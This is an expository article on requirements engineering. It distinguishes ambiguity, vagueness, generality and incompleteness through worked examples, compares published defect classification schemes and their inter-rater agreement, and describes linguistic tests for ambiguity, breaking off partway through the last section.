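# Ambiguity, Incompleteness and Underspecification as Separate Defects in Requirements and Training Tasks

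## Four ways a requirement leaves a question open

A software requirement is a statement of what a system must do or be, written for the people who will build or check it. One example is "The system shall lock an account after five failed logins." Most requirements are in ordinary language, which often leaves the builder with a question. A requirement is ambiguous if it has two meanings and the builder cannot tell which one the author intended. It is incomplete if its meaning is clear but it lacks something the builder needs. People easily confuse the two because either can lead competent builders to produce different things from the same words. The same confusion arises with the written tasks that AI developers use to train and test coding systems, where an automatic checker may reject a solution for breaking a rule that isn't in the task.

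### Who writes requirements and who checks them

*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025), a reference work for a professional certificate, gives "requirement" three senses: a need that a stakeholder perceives, a capability or property that a system shall have, and the written record of either. Defects of wording arise only in the written record. A stakeholder is any person or organisation that influences the requirements or is affected by the system. A requirements specification is a systematic collection of requirements, usually for one system. A defect is a flaw in a document or other piece of work that impairs its intended use, so a sentence of linguistic interest has no defect if it leads every builder and tester to the same program.

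Customers often write a coarse specification of what they want, and the supplier then writes a more detailed one. The requirements engineer collects the needs, writes them down and has them confirmed. Glinz notes that this is usually a role and not a job title. *SWEBOK v4*, the IEEE Computer Society's guide to established knowledge in software engineering, includes among the stakeholders the clients who pay for the software, the customers who decide whether to put it into service, the users who work with it, regulators, support staff and developers. Programmers read the specification to learn what to build, testers to learn what to test, and customers to judge whether they got what they ordered.

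Validation means confirming that the requirements match what the stakeholders need, and verification means confirming that the author has documented them properly. A muddled requirement fails verification even if everybody wants the report it describes. The classic way to find muddled requirements is an inspection, in which a group of experts follows a fixed procedure to review the document against given criteria.

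Little of this material is in a formal notation that would rule out double meanings. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), a handbook on ambiguity for engineers and lawyers, cites a University of Trento survey of businesses that is now more than twenty years old. Of the documents available for requirements analysis, 71.8% were in common natural language, 15.9% in structured natural language and only 5.3% in a formalised language. The handbook also repeats an older estimate, best read as a rule of thumb, that fixing an error takes about ten times as much work during coding as in the requirements, and about 200 times as much after the system is in use.

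### One sentence, four open questions

The following requirement is invented. A manager at an online shop has written it for the programmer who maintains the shop's office software:

> Export open orders and returns from a recent period, sorted by creation date.

"Open" may describe only the orders or both the orders and the returns, though the requirement looks clear enough for a programmer to start work at once. Suppose the period contains 40 open orders, 12 open returns and 300 closed returns. A programmer who applies "open" only to the orders will export 352 records, while one who applies it to both will export 52. This defect is *ambiguity*, which means that a text has two or more distinct readings and the context does not settle which one the author meant. A reading is a meaning that the text can have for a competent reader who knows the context. The programmer needs to ask the manager,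 "Which of these did you mean?" Berry and colleagues call this pattern coordination ambiguity and give the example "young man and woman", where the woman may or may not be young.

Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, call a requirement ambiguous only if it has several interpretations even for a reader who knows the context. By context they mean the rest of the document, the field in which the system will operate, and what developers know about software systems and how people build them. If returns at this shop have no open or closed status, "open" can describe only the orders, and a programmer who knows the shop doesn't need to ask what it describes. A stricter, older IEEE standard calls a specification unambiguous only if every requirement in it has a single interpretation. Berry and colleagues object that no specification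 would pass, since somebody will always understand some sentence differently. They accept documents that enough of the relevant people understand well enough.

"Recent" is a different problem. An order from yesterday is recent and one from three years ago is not, but an order from seven weeks ago could go either way, and thinking about the word will not settle it. This is *vagueness*, where a term has one meaning but no sharp boundary. It leaves open the question "Where is the limit?" Berry and colleagues give the example of "tall", for which a man of 1.8 metres is a borderline case, and nobody can say exactly where the borderline cases begin either. In practice, they consider a requirement vague if it is unclear how to measure whether the system fulfils it, as with "fast response time". The manager could write "the last 30 days" instead, which a tester could check. But choosing 30 is a new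 decision, and the handbook concedes that an arbitrary number may not capture what the author cared about.

*Generality* means that a text has one broad meaning that covers several cases without choosing among them. For example, "sorted by creation date" covers both oldest first and newest first. The phrase is not ambiguous, because it has only one meaning, and it is not vague, because any list either is in date order or is not. Berry and colleagues, following the linguist Cruse, contrast "Sue is visiting her cousin" with "We finally reached the bank". A listener can understand "cousin" without knowing whether the cousin is a man or a woman. "Bank" has no broad meaning that covers both riversides and lenders, so the listener has to pick the one the speaker meant.

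Generality leaves open the question "Does it matter which?", and often it doesn't. If the manager always re-sorts the file in a spreadsheet, either sort direction will do and the requirement has no defect here. If warehouse staff work down the list from the top and the oldest orders should go out first, the direction matters and the requirement has a *missing detail*. A requirement has a missing detail when it is stated but lacks a value, agent, condition or format that it needs, which leaves open the question "What exactly should it be?" One phrase can be general and also have a missing detail, because generality is a property of the wording and a missing detail depends on what the reader needs. The word "export" in the invented sentence may have another missing detail, since the manager has not named a file format.

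In a quiet week, no order or return may match. The system could then write an empty file, write a file with only column headings, or show a message that there is nothing to export. This is an *omitted case*, a situation that the system will meet but no requirement addresses. The question is "What should happen then?" The programmer can settle the sort direction by completing a phrase already in the sentence, but the sentence has no phrase to complete for an empty result.

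Incompleteness covers both missing details and omitted cases, though authors disagree on whether it is itself a kind of ambiguity. Glinz's definition of completeness has two parts that match this division. A single requirement is complete to the degree that it is self-contained, and a document with many requirements is complete to the degree that it contains all the known requirements relevant to its scope. Because only known requirements count, omitting the empty export would not make a document less complete if nobody had thought of it. *SWEBOK v4* sets a stricter standard, that the requirements as a whole should adequately address boundary conditions, exception conditions and security needs. This standard is more useful to a programmer who has to make the software do something in the quiet week. The guide also lists unambiguity as a property of each requirement and completeness as a property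 of the whole collection. An inspector who reads one sentence at a time can therefore find a double meaning, but will have difficulty finding a case that no sentence mentions.

### When several solutions fit and only some will pass

An open question does no harm if the author would accept any sensible answer. A text is *underspecified* when it and its context allow several solutions but the author, or a grader, accepts only some of them. A grader is the set of tests, the rules or the model that decides whether an attempt passes. The builder's question is "Which of the solutions that fit the text will you accept?" Suppose the programmer delivers the file with the oldest record first, and the manager rejects it because she wanted the newest first, although the text didn't specify an order. The same can happen with the returns, the length of the period or the empty file, so any of the defects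 above can leave a text underspecified. Graders of AI coding tasks can also enforce requirements that the task doesn't state.

"Underspecification" has a different meaning in machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to a training procedure that could return many different models, all equally good on held-out data (data of the same kind as the training data, set aside for testing). These models can behave very differently in real use, even if their training differed only in the random starting point. The paper's analogy is a system of linear equations with too few equations. For example, x + y = 10 is solved equally well by 3 and 7 or by 4 and 6. Both senses of the term involve several solutions that fit equally well. In requirements work the gap is in a text, whereas in machine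 learning it is in the data and the selection procedure, so rewording an instruction would not close it.

### Choosing an answer and supplying one

Sorting the defects matters because a reader can choose only among the answers a text contains. A programmer who sees both readings of "open orders and returns" can ask the manager to pick one, and she can answer in one word. Sometimes another requirement or last year's exports will settle the matter without her. For the empty export, the text offers no candidates, so anything the programmer proposes is an invention, and the manager has to decide something she may never have considered. The text also lacks answers for "recent" and the sort direction. The sentence has one meaning at each of those points, and rereading it will not produce a number of days or a direction. A reviewer who labels the empty export "ambiguous" sends the author looking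 for a phrase to reword when there isn't one.

### Choices that nobody notices

So far the programmer has noticed the question and asked it, but often that does not happen. Berry and colleagues describe unrecognised disambiguation, in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. Don Gause, a writer on requirements, put it among the five most important sources of requirements failure, along with badly managed conflict and the lack of a clear problem statement. His list is an expert's judgement, and the handbook gives no counts to support it. Berry (2007), in a set of course slides titled *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents*, describes the same problem in writers, who may not see that a phrase has any meaning besides the one they intended. When the writer and the reader both miss the ambiguity, nobody asks, because the manager and the programmer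 each believe that the sentence is clear. Two programmers can also read the sentence differently. If one writes the screen that counts the records and the other writes the export, the shop may see "52 records" above a file that contains 352.

Missing content can go unnoticed in the same way, because code does something even when the requirement doesn't specify what. A programmer who asks a database for records in date order will normally get the oldest first, since ascending order is the usual default. If there are no records, the output depends on how the export library handles an empty result. The finished program then looks as though somebody decided these points. More careful methods do not remove the risk. Kamsties and colleagues point out that an engineer who translates an ambiguous sentence into a formal model has to pick one interpretation, often without realizing it, and the resulting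 formal requirement can be unambiguous but wrong. The client's experts often cannot read the notation well enough to catch the mistake.

Putting "Is the requirement ambiguous?" on an inspector's checklist also helps little, because an inspector who has noticed only one reading will answer no. Kamsties and colleagues also report a count from one requirements document, in which 4 ambiguities lay in the language alone and 54 were visible only to a reader who knew the context of the project. One document is weak evidence for a general ratio, but the count suggests that "open orders and returns" is an easy example, since any attentive reader can see its different readings.

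Parnas, Asmis and Madey give a harder example, which both the handbook and the inspection paper retell. A requirement called for the pumps of a water tank to shut off if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". That could refer to the mean level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives high values more weight) or the minimum. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice. That choice is dangerous in a tank with large, quick waves. If the surface swings between 99 and 105 metres every two seconds, the minimum never rises above 99 and the pumps keep running, although the average level is 102. Berry and colleagues admit that they too assumed the minimum and saw no ambiguity. They did not know that the tank had waves, and all four rules give the same result when the surface is flat.

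## Where defect classifications put missing information

An inspector who notices a problem in a requirement still has to record what kind it is. Teams often take their list of kinds from a published classification, and these classifications disagree about missing information. Most give it a separate class from ambiguity, but at least one makes it a type of ambiguity. An inspector using that one may tell an author that a sentence is ambiguous when it only lacks a number. The choice of classification also changes the totals for each kind of defect that a manager sees at the end of a project.

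The HITECH Act of 2009 pays American healthcare providers for using electronic health records, and the certification criteria for these systems include an automatic log-off: "Terminate an electronic session after a predetermined time of inactivity." In 2014 Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, in *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, asked graduate students to look for defects in the criteria, and the log-off rule drew three different complaints. The researchers found "predetermined time of inactivity" incomplete, because the rule gives no purpose from which an engineer could work out how much inactivity to allow. They thought the rule might also be vague, because "after" could mean immediately after or at some later point. Most of the students said much the same, but one noticed that "time" can mean a time of day as well as a duration, which would make the rule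 an instruction to end sessions after closing time.

### Schemes with a separate class

IEEE 830, a recommended practice for writing software requirements specifications, lists the qualities of a good specification, and reviewers get defect classes by negating them. Langenfeld, Post and Podelski did this in *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* for a project at the car-parts maker Bosch, using eight classes: incorrect, ambiguous, incomplete, inconsistent, not ranked, not verifiable, not modifiable and not traceable. Under IEEE 830, a specification is unambiguous only if every requirement has a single interpretation, the strict test that Berry and colleagues rejected. It is complete if it includes all significant requirements, defines the software's response to every class of input in every class of situation, labels its figures and defines its units. The "incomplete" class therefore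 covers both missing details, such as an undefined unit, and omitted cases, such as an undefined response to bad input.

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer separated missing information from ambiguity in a 1985 article on formal specification. In his list of typical faults, *silence* is a feature of the problem that no part of the text covers, and *ambiguity* is a part of the text that lets a reader interpret a feature of the problem in at least two ways. The definition of silence fits omitted cases better than missing details. For example, a log-off rule that mentions an idle period without giving its length still covers the idle period.

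Porter, Votta and Basili compared methods of inspecting requirements documents in a 1995 experiment. Margarido's doctoral thesis on software process quality, *EQualPI* (2016), describes their checklist, which had two main groups. Faults of omission were missing functionality, performance, environment or interface. Faults of commission were ambiguous or inconsistent information, incorrect or extra functionality, and material in the wrong section. Ambiguity is grouped with plain mistakes, which makes sense because both are problems in text that the author wrote and can reword, whereas omitted information was never written.

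In *Building a Requirement Fault Taxonomy*, Hayes (2003) adapted a fault list from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for high-risk NASA systems, then revised it after examining faults from six systems, including the International Space Station. One major category, "omitted or missing", has three subcategories: an omitted requirement, missing external constants, and a missing description of the system's initial state. Another, "ambiguous", covers improper translation and lack of clarity. This is the only list in the group whose subcategories come close to separating omitted cases from missing details, since a missing constant is a value that some existing requirement needs.

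Margarido, Faria and colleagues (2011), in *Classification of defect types in requirements specifications*, compiled a new list of defect classes from lists that other researchers had published. They dropped classes that did not suit requirements documents, were too vague or too detailed, or duplicated another class. They also wanted a short list, because earlier work recommended five to nine classes, about as many items as people can hold in short-term memory. They merged "missing" with "incomplete" and "unclear" with "ambiguity". The final list has nine classes: Missing or Incomplete, Incorrect Information, Inconsistent, Ambiguous or Unclear, Misplaced, Infeasible or Non-verifiable, Redundant or Duplicate, Typo or Formatting, and Not Relevant or Extraneous.

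A requirement belongs in Missing or Incomplete if the document does not contain it or if it lacks relevant information. It belongs in Ambiguous or Unclear if its words have more than one interpretation, its information is subjective, or it is hard to understand. Margarido gives the example "An operator shall not have to wait for the transaction to complete", which goes into Ambiguous or Unclear because it depends on each person's interpretation. The corrected version, taken from IEEE 830, requires the system to process 95% of transactions in less than one second. Somebody had to choose both figures because the original sentence does not imply them, so the defect was at least partly a missing detail. Even when a list has separate classes for the two defects, missing information can still end up in the wrong class if the definitions are loose.

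### Incompleteness as a type of ambiguity

Massey and colleagues gave their students a list with six types of ambiguity:

- *Lexical*: a word or phrase has several valid meanings, as in "Melissa walked to the bank."
- *Syntactic*: a sequence of words has several valid grammatical structures, whatever the context, as in "Quickly read and discuss this tutorial."
- *Semantic*: a sentence has more than one interpretation in its context, as in "Fred and Ethel are married", where they may not be married to each other.
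- *Vagueness*: a statement admits borderline cases or relative interpretation, as in "Fred is tall."
- *Incompleteness*: a grammatically correct sentence gives too little detail to convey a specific or needed meaning, as in "Combine flour, eggs, and salt to make fresh pasta."
- *Referential*: a grammatically correct sentence contains a reference that confuses the reader, as in "The boy told his father about the damage. He was very upset."

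A sentence can belong to more than one type. The regulation's demand to "provide certain users with the ability to adjust notifications" about drug interactions is an example of incompleteness, because an engineer cannot tell which users it covers or what they should be able to adjust.

The researchers count incompleteness as a kind of ambiguity because they take an unambiguous statement to be one with a single, clear interpretation. A vague or incomplete statement may have no valid interpretation, so they conclude that it is ambiguous. They also cite earlier work by Annie Antón, one of the paper's four authors, which called incompleteness a form of ambiguity that engineers must address to comply with a policy.

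A broad notion of ambiguity also has a practical advantage for legal texts. Engineers can ask a customer to rewrite a requirement, but they cannot rewrite a regulation. Lawmakers leave some wording open on purpose. For example, they may require "reasonable" encryption because a named algorithm could be out of date in a few years. Engineers therefore need to flag every place where the meaning is unsettled and take the doubtful ones to a legal expert, since a needless flag does less harm than a missed one.

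The argument from "not unambiguous" is weaker than the practical one because it depends on what "clear" means. Any cook can see that the pasta sentence says to combine three ingredients, but a beginner still cannot make the pasta because she has no quantities. She could not name two readings and ask which one the author meant. The sentence is unclear only if "clear" means that it tells readers all they need to know. That definition makes "complete" and "unambiguous" mean the same thing, so the argument does not show that missing quantities create a second meaning. A sentence with no valid interpretation would not have two meanings either. Massey and colleagues acknowledge that linguists treat a vague or general expression as having one broad meaning, and Berry and colleagues separate generality from ambiguity in the same way in their handbook.

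Two students in the study marked one paragraph as unambiguous but disagreed that software engineers should be able to comply with it. The paragraph requires a system to "permit only authorized users to access electronic health information". The researchers suggest that the students read "only" as an absolute guarantee, which software alone cannot give.

The broad term "ambiguity" is misleading mainly when it is used for totals. Massey and colleagues keep the six types apart and write that engineers must disambiguate each type differently. Their total combines all six, with each student finding 33.47 ambiguities on average. More than half of these did not involve a choice between readings, since 9.82 were cases of vagueness and about 9.0 were cases of incompleteness.

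The scheme's definition of incompleteness also begins with "a grammatically correct sentence". A reader can therefore use it to mark a sentence that lacks a detail, but not to record a situation that no sentence covers.

### The log-off rule in six schemes

Suppose the complete specification also has no requirement about unsaved work, such as a half-written note on the screen when the session ends. For each scheme, the table gives the best-fitting class for this gap and for two of the complaints about the rule itself. The Massey entries for those two complaints are the labels that people in the study chose. The other entries come from applying the class definitions to the case, and another reviewer might classify some of them differently.

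| Scheme | The rule gives no length for the idle period | "Time" can be a duration or a time of day | No requirement covers unsaved work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 830 | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Incomplete |
| Meyer | Silence, though the text mentions the period | Ambiguity | Silence |
| Porter, Votta and Basili | Omission | Commission: ambiguous information | Omission: missing functionality |
| Hayes | Omitted or missing: missing external constants | Ambiguous: lack of clarity | Omitted or missing: omitted requirement |
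| Margarido and colleagues | Missing or Incomplete | Ambiguous or Unclear | Missing or Incomplete |
| Massey and colleagues | Ambiguity: incompleteness | Ambiguity: lexical | No class |

Only the Massey scheme has a separate class for the remaining complaint, that "after" has no sharp limit. A reviewer using one of the other lists would probably put it under ambiguity or, with IEEE 830, under "not verifiable". Vagueness therefore also inflates ambiguity counts, even in schemes that keep incompleteness separate.

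The missing length may not be a defect. "Predetermined" suggests that somebody will choose the period, and the regulator may have wanted each hospital to choose its own. If so, the rule is deliberately general, and the engineer should make the period configurable. Massey and colleagues allowed for this by asking students to circle any ambiguity they thought the author intended. For the log-off rule, the average student marked 1.1 ambiguities and considered 0.3 of them intentional. Thirteen students circled a neighbouring rule on emergency access, which does not define "emergency".

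### How far readers agree on the class

The Massey study is the most detailed test of whether people apply such classes consistently. Eighteen students in a Georgia Tech course on privacy technology, policy and law volunteered, and the researchers used the answers of 17. Nine said they were mainly interested in building software, and the researchers called them technologists. The other eight, the policy analysts, were more interested in business or legal questions. After a tutorial in an earlier class, the students had 50 minutes to go through 23 paragraphs (104 lines) and record the line and type of each ambiguity, or mark the paragraph as unambiguous.

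To measure agreement on the counts, the researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares differences between the things that people rate with differences between the people. In the version they chose,

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

where k is the number of readers, B is the variation between items (the mean square between them, in statistical terms) and W is the variation among readers of the same item. If all readers give the same count for an item, W is 0 and the ICC is 1. If readers differ about the same item as much as the items differ from each other, the ICC is near 0. For the number of ambiguities of each type it was 0.316, so a little under a third of the variation went with the items and the rest with the readers. The researchers call this fair agreement. The ICC compares only counts, so two students could agree on it while marking different phrases.

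Whether a paragraph was unambiguous is a yes-or-no question, for which they used Fleiss' kappa. Kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The students' agreement on which paragraphs were ambiguous had a kappa of 0.0446, less than 5% of the way from chance to full agreement. Every student found an ambiguity in a paragraph on laboratory results, and all but one found an ambiguity in the opening paragraph, but they agreed little about the other 21. They agreed even less on whether engineers should be able to build software that complies with a given paragraph (kappa 0.0052).

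Professional background seems to affect how many defects people find, especially in the classes at issue. Technologists found 1.8 times as many incompletenesses as policy analysts, an average of 11.4 per person against 6.3, while policy analysts found 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as technologists. Massey and colleagues suggest that the students' training explains this, since software engineering is concerned with incompleteness and lexical ambiguity is more familiar from grammar and writing. The groups are small, though, and the counts vary widely within them. The standard deviation for technologists' incompletenesses was 10.3, almost as large as the average, so a few very thorough students could have produced much of the gap. One participant marked 55 ambiguities in the first eleven paragraphs and none in the remaining twelve.

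Students also agreed least on incompleteness when they judged the author's intent. Technologists marked an average of 3.2 incompletenesses as intentional, while policy analysts marked 0.1. Excluding incompleteness from the calculation raised agreement on the types of intentional ambiguity from 0.201 to 0.39.

The students put 97.5% of the ambiguities they found under one of the six types and the rest under "other". The types therefore had good coverage, but this doesn't show that the students agreed, because two students could put the same phrase under different types. Massey and colleagues also chose not to compare the answers with an expert's, because they held that a statement is ambiguous if a reader finds it so. That standard is too subjective for some types. The student who noticed the second meaning of "time" could state both meanings, and anyone can check them against the sentence.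 Those who didn't notice it, including the researchers, had missed a real ambiguity.

*A Strategy for Addressing Ambiguity in Regulatory Requirements*, the 2015 follow-up by Massey, Rutledge and colleagues, examined the reasons readers give. Its 48 participants identified 373 ambiguities, and the six types covered 99.1% of them. The participants were consistent about which words and phrases were ambiguous, but they could not state and agree on a consistent rationale for the type they had chosen. The researchers conclude that engineers can probably be trusted to identify problem passages, and that other experts should help resolve them. For anyone sorting defects, the marked phrase is therefore more reliable than the label attached to it.

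In both Massey studies, participants had to find the defects as well as classify them. Margarido and colleagues instead gave graduate and undergraduate students the same defects to classify using the nine classes. They wanted each defect to have only one possible class. They planned to measure kappa, how many students chose a class other than the expected one, how many differed from the majority, and whether some defects were harder to classify unanimously than others. Even with the list cut to nine classes and with written definitions and examples, the students did not all assign the same class to the same defect. Margarido and colleagues took this as a sign that defect classification "is not consensual".

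Agreement was better in the Bosch study, where the researchers had 16 randomly selected defect reports classified twice. The raters agreed on 75% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, which implies that about 42% agreement would be expected by chance. Langenfeld and colleagues describe the classification as moderately stable. Unlike the students, their raters worked at Bosch and could ask a requirements engineer who had been on the project from the start. The reports from the requirements reviews also included a proposed solution, which often shows whether something was missing. With only 16 reports, however, a different result on two of them would have moved the agreement to about 63% or 88%.

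*A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors* (Walia and Carver, 2009) cites earlier researchers who found the classification of requirements faults subjective. It also cites others who criticised existing lists because their classes were not simple, comprehensive, mutually exclusive or intuitive. The Massey types overlap by design. The nine classes of Margarido and colleagues were meant to be mutually exclusive, but people still disagreed about them.

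### How the classes change the counts

The Bosch project developed a converter that links the two voltage levels in a mild hybrid car. About 50 people worked on it, and over 4.5 years they reported 588 defects in the system requirements. Langenfeld and colleagues put 205 of them in the class "incorrect", 154 in "incomplete", 75 in "not modifiable", 48 in "ambiguous", 45 in "not traceable", 31 in "inconsistent", 29 in "not verifiable" and one in "not ranked". The "incomplete" class makes up 26% of the defects and the "ambiguous" class 8%.

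If Bosch had counted incompleteness as a type of ambiguity, it would have counted at least 202 ambiguities from the same reports, or 34%. Ambiguity would have moved from fourth place to second, almost level with incorrect requirements. A manager who saw that figure might train the team in clear writing, which would do little to fix the 154 incomplete requirements.

Some of the 48 ambiguous requirements could fit another class. Langenfeld and colleagues call the word "average" ambiguous partly because the requirement does not specify the exact set of samples, which is a missing detail. The word can also have more than one meaning, as in the water-tank rule, where engineers could take the level to be a mean or a median. A reviewer who records only one class has to choose, and the choice may depend on which problem they thought of first.

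The "incomplete" class is also mixed. At least 62 of its 154 cases were details missing from requirements that already existed. In 18 of these, someone had forgotten to enter a parameter's value in the project database. In another 34, the requirement did not state which versions of the product it applied to. For instance, a rule about the cooling fan did not mention that only some versions have a fan. The other 10 concerned the model of the system's states, where an author had, for example, left out the condition for moving from one state to another.

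Langenfeld and colleagues compare their 26% with a study by Lauesen and Vinter of two much smaller specifications, with 107 and 94 requirements, for a system that locates sources of noise. In that study, about 60% of the requirements defects related to unstated demands, which Langenfeld and colleagues treat as incompleteness. The comparison is shaky because a demand that nobody wrote down is different from a value that somebody forgot to enter. Margarido cites an estimate that omitted requirements cause half of all requirements problems and that ambiguous, unclear, poorly written and incorrect requirements cause the other half. The figures of 26%, 50% and 60% can all be right if their sources defined the classes differently.

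The data offer little evidence that Bosch's figure is low because 509 of its 588 reports came from requirements reviews, where readers easily overlook what is missing. Incomplete requirements made up 27% of the defects found in the reviews and 24% of the 79 found later. If the reviewers had missed omissions much more often than other defects, the later share should have been higher. This evidence is limited because the later group is small and a different person classified it.

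A scheme can also hide a kind of defect by having no class for it. Margarido's survey of earlier lists includes one by Sakthivel from 1991, with the classes incomplete, inconsistent, infeasible, untestable, redundant and incorrect. A reviewer using this list who finds a double meaning has to file it under another class, perhaps untestable, so the project will report no ambiguities.

Repair times at Bosch suggest another reason to keep the classes apart. Among the defects that reviews missed, an incomplete requirement took an average of 17 working hours to fix and an ambiguous one took 11, including rewriting the requirement, changing the product and running new tests. These averages come from 19 incomplete and 7 ambiguous requirements, too few to show that missing content generally takes longer to fix than ambiguity, but merging the classes would have made the comparison impossible.

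### Choosing a scheme for inspection, repair or measurement

There is a good argument for separating omission from commission in inspection. An inspector finds faults of commission by reading the document and omissions by comparing it with something outside it, such as a list of user roles or possible inputs. An inspection plan that includes both groups helps inspectors remember to do both. Porter, Votta and Basili found that inspectors did best when they followed scenarios aimed at particular kinds of fault, including ambiguity and missing functionality. But the experiment compared inspection methods, not classifications, so it supports the division only indirectly.

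The six Massey types work well for checking a single sentence, especially in a law or contract that the reader cannot change. Massey and colleagues suggest checking each statement for each type. In 50 minutes, their students found several subtle ambiguities that the researchers had missed in many readings of the same text. An inspector who uses the list should also search separately for omitted cases.

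Authors repairing a requirement need defect classes that show what to do next. Freie Universität Berlin's *On Defect Taxonomies* gives this as one purpose of classification, since the kind of defect may indicate the best way to do the rework. Hayes's subcategories are useful here because "missing external constants" and "omitted requirement" call for different repairs. IEEE 830 and the nine classes of Margarido and colleagues at least separate rewording from adding information, provided that reviewers look at the proposed correction before they choose a class. A requirement is ambiguous if the correction picks one of two meanings and incomplete if it adds a new number. Under that rule, the requirement that an operator should not have to wait for a transaction would move from Ambiguous or Unclear to Missing or Incomplete. In legal texts, the students' mark for intentional ambiguity has a similar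 use. Massey and colleagues point out that an industry security standard may settle what "reasonable security practices" are, but that a legal expert must resolve any ambiguity the lawmaker did not intend.

Measuring defects requires classes that stay the same across projects and that different people apply in the same way. *A case history of international space station requirement faults* (Hayes et al., 2006) used a tailored fault list to analyse trends on the space station project. Such trends mean little if the people assigning the classes change how they do it during the project. IEEE 830 has the best agreement figure among the schemes above, but that figure rests on 16 reports from one company. A team can get better evidence by having two people classify a sample of its own defects and publishing the kappa with the totals. Langenfeld and colleagues also recommend recording a defect's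 type when someone first reports it. The person writing the report knows the type, whereas the Bosch raters had to reconstruct it long afterwards, which took considerable time.

Counting missing details does not explain why they are missing. Walia and Carver distinguish a fault, which is a flaw in the document, from the error in someone's thinking that caused it, and different errors can produce identical faults. Whoever wrote the log-off rule may have forgotten the length, assumed that every engineer knew it, or lacked the authority to set it. Walia and Carver report that IBM and Computer Sciences Corporation cut their defects by 50% over two-year periods by tracing samples of faults back to their causes. A team that wants fewer missing values in its next specification therefore has to record each fault's cause as well as its class.

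## Testing whether a sentence has two meanings or one broad meaning

In the second Massey study, participants agreed on which phrases were ambiguous but not on why each phrase belonged to the type they had chosen. Linguists have tests for one of these decisions, whether a sentence has two meanings or one broad meaning that covers several cases. *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, a 1975 book chapter by Zwicky and Sadock, describes the tests linguists commonly used at the time, and most of them also work on requirements. A reviewer can write out the supposed readings, try them on a concrete situation, and then look for borderline cases.

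### Write out each reading

The reviewer writes each supposed reading as a sentence of its own and asks whether the words of the requirement could mean that. Berry gives a good sentence to practise on: "All the lights in any room have a single on-off switch." It could mean that each light has its own switch, or that all the lights in a room share one. The words yield both readings because "all" and "a single" can apply in either order. In logical notation, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃! means "there is exactly one", the readings are:

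∀ light y, ∃! switch x such that x controls y

∃! switch x such that ∀ light y, x controls y

Linguists call this scope ambiguity. An electrician wiring a room with four lights has to know whether to fit four switches or one.

Another of Berry's examples is "The spam filter only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam." Grammatically, this means the filter marks spam but doesn't delete it. According to Berry, most native speakers take it to mean that the filter marks spam and no other mail. Both are sensible things for a spam filter to do, so a reviewer should write down the readings people actually give a sentence as well as the one the grammar allows.

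This step already removes some false alarms. For example, a reviewer might write "oldest first" and "newest first" as two meanings of "sorted by creation date" in the shop manager's requirement. No word in the phrase specifies a direction, so the reviewer has added that detail.

Paraphrases cannot prove that a sentence is ambiguous. Zwicky and Sadock treat a difference in understanding as necessary but not sufficient for ambiguity. For example, a person could paraphrase "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" to say that the sister is older or younger, or that she holds the post by birth or by merit. The sentence has one meaning, which leaves these details unspecified.

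They also warn against testing a sentence by adding words to it. Adding "white" to "She wore a sweater" makes the sentence more definite, but an added word does that whether a sentence has two meanings or one broad meaning. In the first case it selects a meaning, and in the second it supplies a detail. Requirements reviewers can easily make this mistake because they often propose a rewording when they report a defect. "Sorted by creation date, newest first" is clearer than the original phrase, but that doesn't show that the original had two meanings.

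### Try the readings on one situation

The reviewer next describes a situation in which one paraphrase is true and the other is false. For the lights, this could be a room with four lights and four switches. One person can say that the lights have a single switch, meaning one each. Another can deny this because there are four switches. Both are using English correctly, which is possible only if the sentence has two meanings.

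For a requirement, the test uses pass and fail in place of true and false. In the shop's export, a file with 352 records passes if "open" describes only the orders and fails if it also describes the returns.

The test has to use the original wording, since two paraphrases will nearly always differ in some situation. Suppose a file lists the oldest record first. The paraphrase "newest first" is false of this file, but that doesn't show that "sorted by creation date" has two readings, because nobody can correctly say of the file, "This isn't sorted by creation date." The manager can complain only that she wanted the other order. The phrase has one broad meaning, which is true of files sorted in either order.

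The word "cousin", which Berry and colleagues use as an example of generality, gives the same result. If Sue's cousin is a man, you can't say, "He isn't her cousin, he's a man." The word also leaves out his height, age and eye colour. If every unstated detail created another meaning, every word would have thousands. Norvig makes a similar point in *Dimensions of Ambiguity* about "I'll do it tomorrow", which doesn't specify morning or afternoon. He doesn't count this as true ambiguity because language always describes the world incompletely. Berry and colleagues leave generality out of the handbook's advice because it looks like ambiguity only when compared with what the writer and reader expect.

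Expectations about unstated details can be strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "I ordered filet mignon", which does not specify whether the meat should come raw or cooked. A diner served raw meat in a restaurant will say that this isn't what she meant, while a customer at a butcher's shop will be content with it. "Filet mignon" means the same in both places, and the setting supplies the missing detail. A manager's angry rejection of a file is therefore weak evidence that the requirement had a second meaning.

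Zwicky and Sadock use a denial test for words whose narrow meaning falls inside a broad one. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one, so a breeder can say without contradiction, "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch." But "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" is a contradiction, because "lion" has no separate meaning restricted to males. Suppose a company requires all users to change their passwords every 90 days. If its staff would accept the sentence "She isn't a user; she's an administrator," then they use "user" in a narrow sense that excludes administrators. If other documents count administrators among the users, the requirement is ambiguous, and the author has to say whether administrators must change their passwords.

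### Join two cases with "and so does"

The words "and so did" stand in for a phrase the speaker would otherwise repeat, and they must have the same meaning as that phrase. Zwicky and Sadock's example is "I called her a cab, and so did George". It can mean that the speaker and George both phoned for a taxi for her, or that both told her she was a taxi. Only as a joke can it mean that one phoned for a taxi and the other told her she was one.

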